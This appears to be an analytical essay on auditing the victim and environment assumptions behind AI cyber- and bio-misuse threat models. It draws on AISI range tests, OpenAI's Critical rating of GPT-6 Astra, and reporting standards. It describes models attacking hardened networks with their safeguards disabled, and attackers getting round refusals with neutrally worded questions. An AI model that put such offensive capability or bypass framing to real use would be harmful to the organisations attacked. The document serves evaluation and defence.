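# Assumptions about victims and environments in AI misuse threat models, and how to audit them

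## What a misuse threat model takes for granted

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm someone, for instance by breaking into a company's network, defrauding a person or preparing a biological weapon. Researchers cannot carry out a real attack to measure the damage, so they test the AI model against a stand-in, such as a practice network, a volunteer who reads messages or a harmless laboratory exercise. They then infer from the results what a real attack would do. How well that inference holds depends on how closely the stand-in resembles the people and systems an attacker would meet, which published studies often don't state.

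A threat model connects a test to the real world by describing who attacks, with what means, against which victim, past which defenses, and with what harm. AI developers adapted threat modeling from computer security and national security. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines it as anticipating how attackers might use advanced AI "to achieve harmful outcomes" and mapping the pathways to those outcomes. The definition does not mention victims, leaving them implicit in the pathways.

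A victim assumption is anything researchers take for granted about the system, person or population that would suffer the harm. An environment assumption is about the conditions of the attack, such as monitoring, equipment, suppliers or time.

### One attack from start to finish

Suppose a criminal of modest skill wants to extort money from an accounting firm with forty employees. The criminal has bought one employee's password and wants a language model to find a weakness in the firm's network, reach the server with the client files, lock the files and demand payment.

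The AI developer's safeguards come first, since the model may refuse to help. If it does help, the outcome also depends on the firm. The AI model can find a weakness only if there is one, so whoever writes the threat model has to decide how old the firm's software is, whether anyone installed last month's security updates, and how much of the network one employee's password opens. Defenses matter at every later step too. Monitoring software may raise an alarm, but that helps only if somebody reads it before the criminal locks the files. The firm loses a day's work if it has a good backup from last night, but otherwise it may pay the ransom or go out of business.

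The same criminal using the same model may do a firm no harm or put it out of business, depending on facts about the firm that tests of the model alone cannot reveal.

### A completed task and an estimate of harm

A capability result shows how often a model completed a task under certain conditions, while a risk estimate describes how often an attack would happen, against whom, and with what loss. Researchers who work on capability tests often acknowledge this gap. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines such a capability as a potential that "does not measure realized harm", because harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters are applied to its output. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of cyber tests, warns against treating test scores as the probability of real incidents.

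*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the path from capability to use into three stages: whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, how well and how cheaply it does it, and whether anyone uses it that way. Forecasts of the last stage are routinely wrong. The paper gives the example of US analysts in the 1980s, who feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide.

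Cyber researchers mainly use two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, the model connects to a server with a weakness and has to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Grading is easy because it only requires checking whether the string matches. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) noted that these tasks run mostly on Linux servers, that every machine is usually visible to every other, that false trails are rare, and that the tasks hardly ever include monitoring that the attacker must avoid. The second kind of exercise, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network for practicing or testing attacks, with a more realistic layout and goals beyond finding a string. AISI's ranges at the time still began with the attacker inside the network, a head start known as a foothold.

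AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. In three of ten attempts, the model also finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but could not tell from the tests whether it could attack well-defended ones. By December there was less doubt. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and did so in every completed run.

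Even this result measures only capability. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as its US counterpart CAISI has also done to measure the most a model can do. The result doesn't measure how many real companies have networks like these, or how many criminals would try to attack them.

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than without it. Researchers measure it in trials that compare a group with access to a model to a control group without access (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). Marginal risk is the harm that AI adds beyond what existing tools allow, given existing defenses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats the two terms as interchangeable and notes that studies of marginal risk are often called "uplift studies". It is safer to keep them separate. A chatbot may help a novice do twice as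 well on a laboratory exercise, which is large uplift, but marginal risk stays near zero if some later obstacle stops novices whether or not they have the chatbot.

### Existing defenses as a step of their own

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. Their subject was open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but the steps fit almost any misuse study:

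1. Identify the threat, including the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the open model.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the risk that the model adds to this starting point.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Existing defenses deserve a separate step because they determine how much harm a new capability causes. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it, so a model that writes such messages may add little harm. But the volume of generated child sexual abuse images may overwhelm the police who deal with them now.

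Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier misuse studies with these steps and judged six of them incomplete rather than wrong. They argued that none of these studies could show on its own that open models increase the risk to society.

Kapoor and colleagues' own worked example shows why the assumptions need writing down. In February 2024, they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. They stated that this judgment assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically. Anyone who wants to cite the judgment today has to check whether those assumptions still hold given the models that AISI tested in 2026, which is possible only because the paper listed them.

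### Four kinds of assumption

Sorting assumptions by the evidence that could check them helps with an audit. Most are about how targets are configured, how people behave, what defenses already exist, or what would happen without AI. Assumptions of any of these kinds can raise or lower an estimate.

Target configuration covers software versions, patches, accounts, network layout and security controls. Capture-the-flag servers are designed to have a way in, so applying success rates on them to companies in general overstates harm. Readers of AISI's April tests could instead underestimate the harm to industrial sites. Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a range focused on the technology that runs industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. As AISI pointed out, this failure is weak evidence about how well the model can attack industrial systems.

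Assumptions about human behavior include what attackers will choose to do, which is easier to overlook than whether a victim will answer a fraudulent message. Researchers overestimate harm when they assume that criminals will adopt a technique because it works in a laboratory. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misreads them. The 2013 paper that started the topic has more than 18,000 citations, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematically optimized kind to cause harm in a working system.

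Researchers underestimate harm when they assume that attackers reveal their criminal intent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 8 percent of the openly criminal requests in an existing test set, but with 93 percent of the neutrally worded technical questions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote to resemble what an attacker would ask. Some of those questions also have honest uses, so the comparison is imperfect, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to quirks of wording.

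Assumptions about existing defenses usually inflate a risk estimate by leaving out defenders. Nobody was watching the network in AISI's April ranges, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so a noisy attack counted as much as a silent one. An estimate can also be too low because it assumes defenses that some organizations don't have. Kapoor and colleagues assume that defenders will invest in the newest tools, which lowers the estimate for every organization, including those that never will.

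A threat model may also omit a comparison with what attackers could do without AI, which leads readers to attribute too much of the harm to AI. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the resulting paper drew attention from policymakers and the press. Goldstein and Sastry object that the exercise did not establish whether the chatbot did better than a search engine, and that later studies that made such a comparison had less clear results.

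A poorly chosen baseline can also hide harm. The *International AI Safety Report* warns of a "boiling frog" problem, in which evaluators ask only what a new model adds to existing technology, so every step may look small while the total keeps growing. If each of ten releases increased expected harm by 5 percent, the total would rise by 63 percent, but each comparison would show only a 5 percent increase.

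### Can capability tests show risk?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who work at Cisco, answer no. Risk assessment in other fields involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Picking a task for a cyber test identifies a hazard, and measuring the model's success rate gives part of the frequency estimate, but the rest of that estimate and the consequences are missing.

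Apart from the model's own reliability, four factors in the framework determine how often attackers would use a capability: whether it cuts their costs, whether it lets them attack many victims at once, how little skill it takes, and whether it helps them get past existing defenses. Three more determine the impact: who the attackers are and what they want, whether the capability makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it enables people who could not have attacked before.

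Lukošiūtė and Swanda assessed the risk from chat assistants that answer an attacker's technical questions. On a set of 100 questions, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied at least 90 percent of the time and answered correctly 33 to 55 percent of the time. The researchers rated the risk as moderate because the help saved attackers some time but didn't cut their costs much or enable complete beginners to carry out a whole attack. The three models are long out of date and the researchers expected accuracy to rise, so the rating is no longer reliable, even if the reasoning behind it still holds.

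It still has two gaps. The verdict "moderate" doesn't specify a frequency or a loss, and the seven factors are nearly all about attackers. Evasion and novelty involve defenses, but no factor covers the condition of the victim, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about what happens to the accounting firm.

Supporters of broad capability testing have a reply, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda set out themselves, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening and that a change in technology can suddenly make an impractical attack practical. On this view, broad testing provides early warning. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) similarly limit the role of dangerous-capability tests in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, where the results feed into a separate risk assessment. Developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would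 be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves by itself, so the generous assumptions about the attacker are deliberate. The UK government similarly described AISI's results as "controlled tests, not real-world use" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025).

This reply is good but incomplete. AISI's result on a weak network came about eight months before its result on a stronger one, which is roughly how a useful warning should work. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also fairly answer that researchers cannot build defenses against everything and need some way to choose.

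But early warning also rests on assumptions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies the assumptions that a model which shows no sign of a capability in tests probably cannot do harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker precursors before the dangerous ability arrives. An unsuitable target can undermine both, as Cooling Tower nearly did. A target can also become too easy, and evaluators learn little from one that every new model can beat. AISI wrote in April that ranges without defenses would no longer separate the most capable models from one another.

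### A precedent: asking the people who run the systems

Researchers in a neighboring field study attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting a model's training data, rather than attacks that use AI as a tool. They have already compared their assumptions about victims with practice. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) took the six attacks that academics study most and worked out what each requires the attacker to see or change. They then asked 271 people who work with AI in industry whether outsiders could see or change those things in their own systems.

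All six attacks were possible somewhere, but the academics had been "too generous with the attacker". Of 16 papers on corrupting training data, 13 assumed the attacker could alter 10 to 30 percent of it. Fewer than 11 percent of the practitioners took that share of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it, and 30 percent used no public data at all. In eight of eleven papers on fooling a finished model by trial and error, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries to the model. Under 5 percent of practitioners reported a limit in that range. About 37 percent allowed no queries, about 16 percent allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit.

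Closed data did not guarantee a safe system either, because nearly half of the practitioners adapted a model that someone else had trained. An attacker can get in through that model without access to the company's data.

The answers are self-reported, date from 2023, and come from English speakers, disproportionately in Europe. Grosse and colleagues caution that the real exposure may be higher, since practitioners can report only the channels they know about. Even so, the survey replaced a single imagined victim with data on a range of real ones. A misuse researcher could do the same for the accounting firm by asking a few hundred small companies how quickly they install updates and when they last tested a backup.

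## Listing the assumptions in a published study

An assumption register is a table with one row for each assumption a study makes about victims or environments. Grosse and colleagues needed something similar before they could question practitioners. A reader can build a register for a misuse study from the published documents alone, and its gaps are often the most useful part.

### The five columns

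Suppose researchers report that a model broke into a simulated office network through a known flaw in a file server, and someone wants to know what this means for the forty-person accounting firm. The first column lists each assumption as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The network is realistic" is too vague to check. "The file server lacks an update that its maker released two months ago" is better because a survey of real firms could show how common that is.

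The second column records whether the paper states the assumption, leaves it to be inferred, or omits it. A reader can infer the missing update, because the attack would have failed if someone had installed the fix. The paper may not mention whether anyone was watching the network.

The third column lists the real population that the test should represent, such as accounting firms with fewer than fifty employees. The auditor has to fill it in before judging realism, because a server two months behind on updates might be ordinary in a small firm and unheard of in a bank.

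The fourth column lists evidence that the assumption holds. A statement by the authors isn't enough, because they may be wrong about their test. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes such a case, in which Anthropic reported that a capture-the-flag environment run by an outside party had live internet access, although the prompt presented it as an offline simulation.

The fifth column gives the likely direction of bias, which depends on the population. For example, a test on an outdated server overstates the harm to firms that update automatically but may be about right for other firms.

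### Where to look

The methods section is the natural place to start, but some decisive details appear elsewhere. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by a company that tests the offensive cyber skills of AI models, has a section on the test configuration, but mentions only in a later case study that one browser ran without its content sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer. On an ordinary computer, the attacker would have needed another flaw to get past the sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states in a note beside a chart that the scores reflect the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, which is wider than an ordinary user's.

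A hint in the task prompt gives the attacker knowledge about the victim. If the prompt in the office-network test named the file server as the weak point, anyone who applied the result to the accounting firm would be assuming that a criminal already knew the firm's weak point.

Scoring rules contain assumptions about how often an attacker can fail without being stopped. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, while its average success rate was 59 percent. Nine out of ten is the better guide if victims don't notice failed attempts, but 59 percent is closer if the first failure alerts them.

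Exclusion rules can change a score just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports a score of 48.44 percent on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and 63.46 percent after an adjustment for refusals. If the adjustment drops the refused questions, as it does for another set of biology tests in the card, anyone using the higher figure is assuming that an attacker can get around refusals and that the model would do as well on the refused questions as on the rest. OpenAI revised the card several times in September, once to correct health scores from a misconfigured test, so a register should give the date of the version it describes.

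### How safety frameworks describe victims

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, which specify the capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

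A model reaches the Critical level by meeting either of two conditions. The exploit condition requires it to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't know about) without human help, for flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The full-attack condition requires it to devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against "hardened targets", given only a general goal.

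These thresholds describe the victim almost entirely through a few adjectives. OpenAI's threshold table doesn't define "hardened", distinguish it from "reasonably hardened", or give a number for "many". It also doesn't list the critical systems, although the description of the risk mentions military and industrial ones. The accounting firm might or might not count as reasonably hardened if it installs updates automatically and requires a code at login.

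OpenAI is more exact about other parts of its threat models. A footnote defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The biology threshold defines a novice attacker as anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

OpenAI loosened the wording further when it announced Astra's rating. It printed both conditions in full, but its plain-language summary described attacks "across many well-protected systems" and did not mention critical systems or every level of severity.

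Vague thresholds are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues allow that some discretion may be practical while the technology is so uncertain. But OpenAI's footnote does put numbers on "severe", and the company could define "hardened" in a similar way by naming a published security standard and a limit on how long updates can go uninstalled.

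OpenAI may still do so. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it rated Astra under the existing wording.

### A register for the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI assigned the rating on September 1 and released the system card two days later.

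The strongest evidence in OpenAI's card comes from two tests on widely used software, one on a browser and the other on the kernel, or core, of an operating system. Astra received a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not offer ideas.

After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official stable release, which took another 12 hours. If nobody had checked the build, the rating would have relied on a target weaker than the public version. The operating system was in a hardened configuration, and Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of it in less than 12 hours.

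OpenAI also reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs scripts in Chrome. The score adds little to the case for the exploit condition, which concerns unknown flaws. The model received a description of each flaw and the fix for it, and OpenAI suspects that exposure to old flaws in training inflated the score.

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and devices without planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular reports these success rates by predicted difficulty:

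| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

There were seven Elite challenges. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

The register below covers the two expert-led tests, which carry most of the weight in the rating.

| Assumption | Status | Real population | Evidence | Likely bias |
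|---|---|---|---|---|
| The browser has its usual protections | Stated; product and settings withheld | Browsers in organizations that run critical systems | The attack also worked on the official stable release | Probably small |
| The operating system is hardened | Stated; settings withheld | Computers in those organizations | None public | Unclear |
| A few products can stand for "many" critical systems | Inferable | Industrial, financial and military systems | Irregular saw successes on databases, phones and browsers, but none on fully hardened targets | Overstates harm |
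| The attacker has the source code | Stated | Makers and users of open and closed software | True of open-source products | Overstates harm for closed software |
| Someone opens the attacker's file, or the attacker already has a user account | Stated | Employees and their computers | None given | Overstates harm |
| Nobody notices the attack and responds | Inferable from the laboratory setting | Organizations with security staff | None given | Overstates harm |
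| The attacker can pay for up to 64 helper agents for many hours | Stated; cost absent | Criminal groups and states | None given | Overstates harm from small groups |
| No expert guides the model | Stated | Attackers of all skill levels | OpenAI notes that people usually direct such work | Understates harm from skilled attackers |
| The victim runs current software | Stated for the browser | All users, including those slow to update | Attackers can also use flaws that already have a fix | Understates harm to slow updaters |

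An incident in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* illustrates the last row. Developers had added a fix to a program's public source code 55 minutes before a test began. GPT-5.6 Sol found the fix, identified what it repaired, and broke into the unrepaired version within five hours of the fix appearing. Users got the next release four days later. A test on fully updated software leaves out that interval and the weeks or months some victims take to install an update.

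The assumption about "many" critical systems matters most for the exploit condition, because the assumptions in the other rows affect how much harm Astra could do but not whether two products are enough to meet it. OpenAI doesn't specify which condition Astra met. OpenAI's expert-led tests are mainly relevant to the exploit condition, while Irregular's ten scenarios and AISI's later Zero Energy test are closer to a full attack.

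The purpose of the rating also affects how strictly to read it. OpenAI must have safeguards for a model rated Critical during development as well as at release, so reading "many" generously causes some delay, while reading it strictly could leave a dangerous model without protection. That is a good reason to require safeguards on the basis of a few products, but it doesn't make those products a representative sample for estimating harm.

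### Two meanings of "hardened"

OpenAI rated Astra as able to defeat hardened systems, and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened ones. OpenAI put both findings in the same card without reconciling them. They are compatible if the two companies use "hardened" for different levels of security, which seems to explain most of the discrepancy.

*FrontierCyber*, Irregular's description of the test's design, states that targets keep their normal defenses wherever the test environment allows. Some of the systems that Astra broke into may therefore already be hardened in OpenAI's sense. "Fully hardened" must mean something more, but Irregular doesn't define it. Irregular's earlier report on GPT-5.6 Sol described "clear limitations against hardened targets", without the word "fully". The added word may reflect a stricter standard for a stronger model or just a change of phrasing.

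The Elite label doesn't supply the missing definition either. Irregular predicts a challenge's difficulty before any model attempts it, based on the strength of the defenses, the programming language, past security scrutiny, the attacker's starting access and the likely number of steps. A challenge could therefore be Elite mainly because the attacker starts with very little access. The predictions are also rough, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

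Astra failed all seven Elite challenges, so they are probably harder for it than the Hard ones. If it had the same 39 percent chance on each Elite challenge as on a Hard one, and the challenges were independent, it would fail all seven about 3 percent of the time (0.61⁷). But seven failures are weak evidence that it cannot solve such challenges at all, because with a 30 percent chance on each, it would still fail all seven about 8 percent of the time.

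Effort could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours in total on the browser, with up to 64 helpers, whereas Irregular doesn't report the time or computing limits for its runs. To test this, Astra could attack the browser under Irregular's limits and Irregular's Elite challenges with OpenAI's resources. The September evidence supports the narrower conclusion that Astra could break some widely used and well-protected products when it had the source code and plenty of time.

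### What reporting standards ask for

Authors would leave fewer gaps if they followed a reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Developers have to explain how they built and scored a test, which version of the model they used, which safeguards were active and how well people do on the same questions. They also have to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong. A reviewer gives each criterion a full point, half a point or nothing, and counts only information in the report itself.

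McCaslin and colleagues ask for a threat model that covers the type of attacker, the means of misuse and the AI capability that would help, but not the victims or existing defenses. Their sample text describes attackers with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, and includes the assumption that laboratory technique is a major barrier for many of them. This description of the attackers is usefully exact, but the sample contains nothing about the exposed population, the suppliers the attackers would have to deal with, or the public health response.

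The omission is understandable in a standard for question-and-answer tests, which have no target to configure. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly simple to extend the standard to cybersecurity, but the omission would matter more there because software versions, security settings and monitoring could decide a test's outcome. None of the 28 criteria covers these details. The closest one calls for mentioning major limits on a test's relevance to the threat. A cyber version would need a few more lines on the target's configuration, the attacker's starting access, the defenders and the population the target represents.

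McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a test that gets full marks could still be unsound. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three earlier reports with the standard and found them weakest on sample questions and testing conditions. Sample questions are especially useful to an auditor because they show what the target was.

Government guidance also covers some of this information. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* advises evaluators to record the model, settings and prompts. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that they state the context of use that a test should inform, which is the most obvious place to describe a victim.

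### Checking details that are too hazardous to publish

OpenAI withheld the names and detailed configurations of the browser and operating system because some users may not have a fix yet. That is a sensible precaution, but it means readers cannot tell how hardened the operating system was.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest two remedies. Developers can black out the dangerous parts of a sample question if readers can still judge how complex it is. They can also omit a detail if they confirm in the report that they gave it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. OpenAI did part of this for biology by showing three unpublished attack scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback. Its account of the browser and operating-system tests doesn't mention any outside party that confirmed the configurations.

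A reviewer could go through the register's rows and confirm, without naming the product, that the version was current on the day of the test and that every protection that is normally on was on. A general statement that the evidence looks sound would not help much. The software's makers could also confirm these details, since OpenAI reported the flaws to them.

Some of the secrecy can be temporary. OpenAI could publish the settings once most users have installed the fix. Delayed publication won't work for dangerous biological details, and it works less well for the test tasks. Guidance in a UK AI Security Institute round-up recommends withholding cyber datasets partly to prevent contamination, where a model has seen the test material in training.

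### Silence and one-sided lists

When a study leaves out a detail, the right entry is "absent", with the direction of bias "unclear", followed by a question to the authors. The omission doesn't show that the study made a false assumption. Irregular, for example, gives no time limit for its runs, but they weren't necessarily short. Kapoor and colleagues made a similar distinction when they judged six misuse studies incomplete rather than wrong.

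A register can also mislead even when every entry is accurate, because whoever compiles it may list only the assumptions that support one conclusion. Someone who considers the Astra rating exaggerated could list the source code, the helper agents and the missing defenders but omit the lack of expert guidance and the up-to-date software, which may make the rating too mild. One precaution is to ask a person who expects the opposite conclusion to add rows before anyone uses the register.

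Some rows affect the result more than others, so counting the rows on each side doesn't show whether a study overstates or understates harm overall. Most of the biased rows in the Astra register point toward overstated harm, but the row on current software could outweigh them if most potential victims are slow to install updates.

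## Checking the target systems in cyber tests

Assumptions about the target are usually the easiest part of a cyber register to check. The people who build a test can look up which version of the software is on the test server, for example, whereas deciding whether a security team would have noticed an attack takes judgment. The main difficulty is knowing which facts about the target to ask for.

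### Seven choices that define a target

Some designers write a small program with a flaw in it, while others install a product that companies use. Tests on a small invented program tend to overstate what a model can do, because the flaw is easier to find in less code. They can also understate it, because the model's training data includes manuals and discussions of popular products but nothing about a program written last month. A product name and version number show which kind of target was used. Authors who withhold these details for safety can still confirm that the software is a public release.

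To check patch level, an auditor needs the date of the test and the date of the newest update on the target machines. If the gap is long, the test overstates the harm to victims who update promptly. "Fully updated" isn't enough without a date, because a test range can take months to build and its software gets older in the meantime.

Planted weaknesses lead to overstated harm in a range, as they do in capture-the-flag tasks, and the published description often shows that they were planted. If a range has exactly 32 steps, its designers knew the route before any model tried it. When no route is planted, success is more impressive, but failure is harder to interpret because there may be no way in.

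Network size can bias a result in either direction. A small network is easier for a model to navigate, but it also has fewer forgotten servers and careless users to exploit. Besides the number of machines, an auditor needs to know how many people use them and whether the organization relies on cloud services.

A real attacker would first have to obtain whatever access the model has at the start, such as a password or a position inside the network. A test that starts with this access overstates the harm from attackers who start with nothing, but is realistic for the criminal in the accounting-firm example, who has already bought a password. Authors normally state the starting access they intended, but the model's actual access can be different, so it is worth asking whether anyone checked what the model's machine could reach before the test began.

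Hints in the prompt make a test overstate harm unless a real attacker would have the same information. Only the full prompt reliably shows how much help the model had, since "a high-level goal" could mean one sentence or a page of directions.

A test without internet access generally understates what an attacker could do, because real attackers can look up documentation and download tools. A live connection can inflate the score if someone has posted a solution to the test. Connection logs are better evidence of internet access than the prompt, which was wrong in the case Anthropic reported.

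### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI changed several of these choices between its spring and autumn ranges. The table lists the completed runs it reported.

| Range | Model | Reported | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By mid-May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | By mid-May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
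| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | By mid-May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from initial scouting to control of the whole network. Counting only completed runs ignores partial progress. AISI found that the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. A criminal who only wants an accounting firm's client files may not need the last ten steps, so an auditor should ask at which step the harm would already have occurred.

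Each model could use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, so the April counts understate what an attacker with more money could do. But the counts also tend to overstate what an attacker could do, because the models started with a foothold and faced no defenders.

Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an industrial range, in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version of the model completed it in three of ten attempts. Any reassurance about industrial sites based on the April result would have lasted only about a month.

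With only ten attempts, a gap at least as wide as three successes against six would arise by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones. The newer version also finished a range that no model had finished before, which is stronger evidence of progress.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network has separate account systems for the corporate, management and research divisions. Staff use single sign-on, and administrators do their most sensitive work on a dedicated computer. The machines sign or encrypt the traffic between them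 and run security software automatically. In this test, "hardened" means having controls like these.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test of whether a model could find a path through a network whose design had already been through threat modeling and a security review. The network had no planted attack route. The models' only instruction was to gain administrator control of the research division's Windows systems. They started on a separate attack machine with a connection to the network but no login, and they had no internet access.

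GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI acknowledges that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped it. The network had no planted route, so Sol's failures alone could have meant that there was no way in, and they are informative only because the two Astra models found one.

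GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The news story *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) made the result look even faster by leading with the quickest of the twelve runs, which cost $50 and took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fit within April's limit, so a bigger budget doesn't explain why it did so much better than the spring models.

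The models also formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Zorz reports that AISI had not seen this behavior in any of its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. If its true rate were 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5 percent of the time. The runs are much weaker evidence about other networks, because AISI used the same network each time, so any weakness peculiar to Zero Energy was present in every run.

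Several conditions made this target easier to attack than a well-run company. It had no security team to respond to an attack, an omission large enough to need separate treatment. AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well with the range's virtual machine setup. To complete the range, a model had to recover a secret of roughly that kind. Credential Guard doesn't cover every place where a network keeps such secrets, so turning it off may not have mattered, but a reviewer with access to the logs could check whether it did.

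The updates on the machines dated from before September 2026, so they were at least ten weeks old when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. Their age affects the result only if some step of the attack relied on a flaw that a software maker had fixed during those weeks. In that case, the result applies to targets that are slow to install updates and may not apply to others.

It is harder to tell which way other features bias the results. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no real users, legacy systems or cloud services. AISI acknowledges that a fully on-premises network is unusual today. An attacker in a larger, messier network has more to search, but probably also more mistakes to find.

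The disabled safeguards and the use of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra belong in the register, even though they concern the attacker's tool rather than the target, because they limit who the result applies to. The result is relevant to an attacker who has stolen the model or bypassed its safeguards. It doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version, which Thesis9 says OpenAI launched with tighter protections.

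### What the setup error changes

A misconfigured router in the range gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They could make their connections appear to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. In effect, they started with a foothold in the network, though still without a login.

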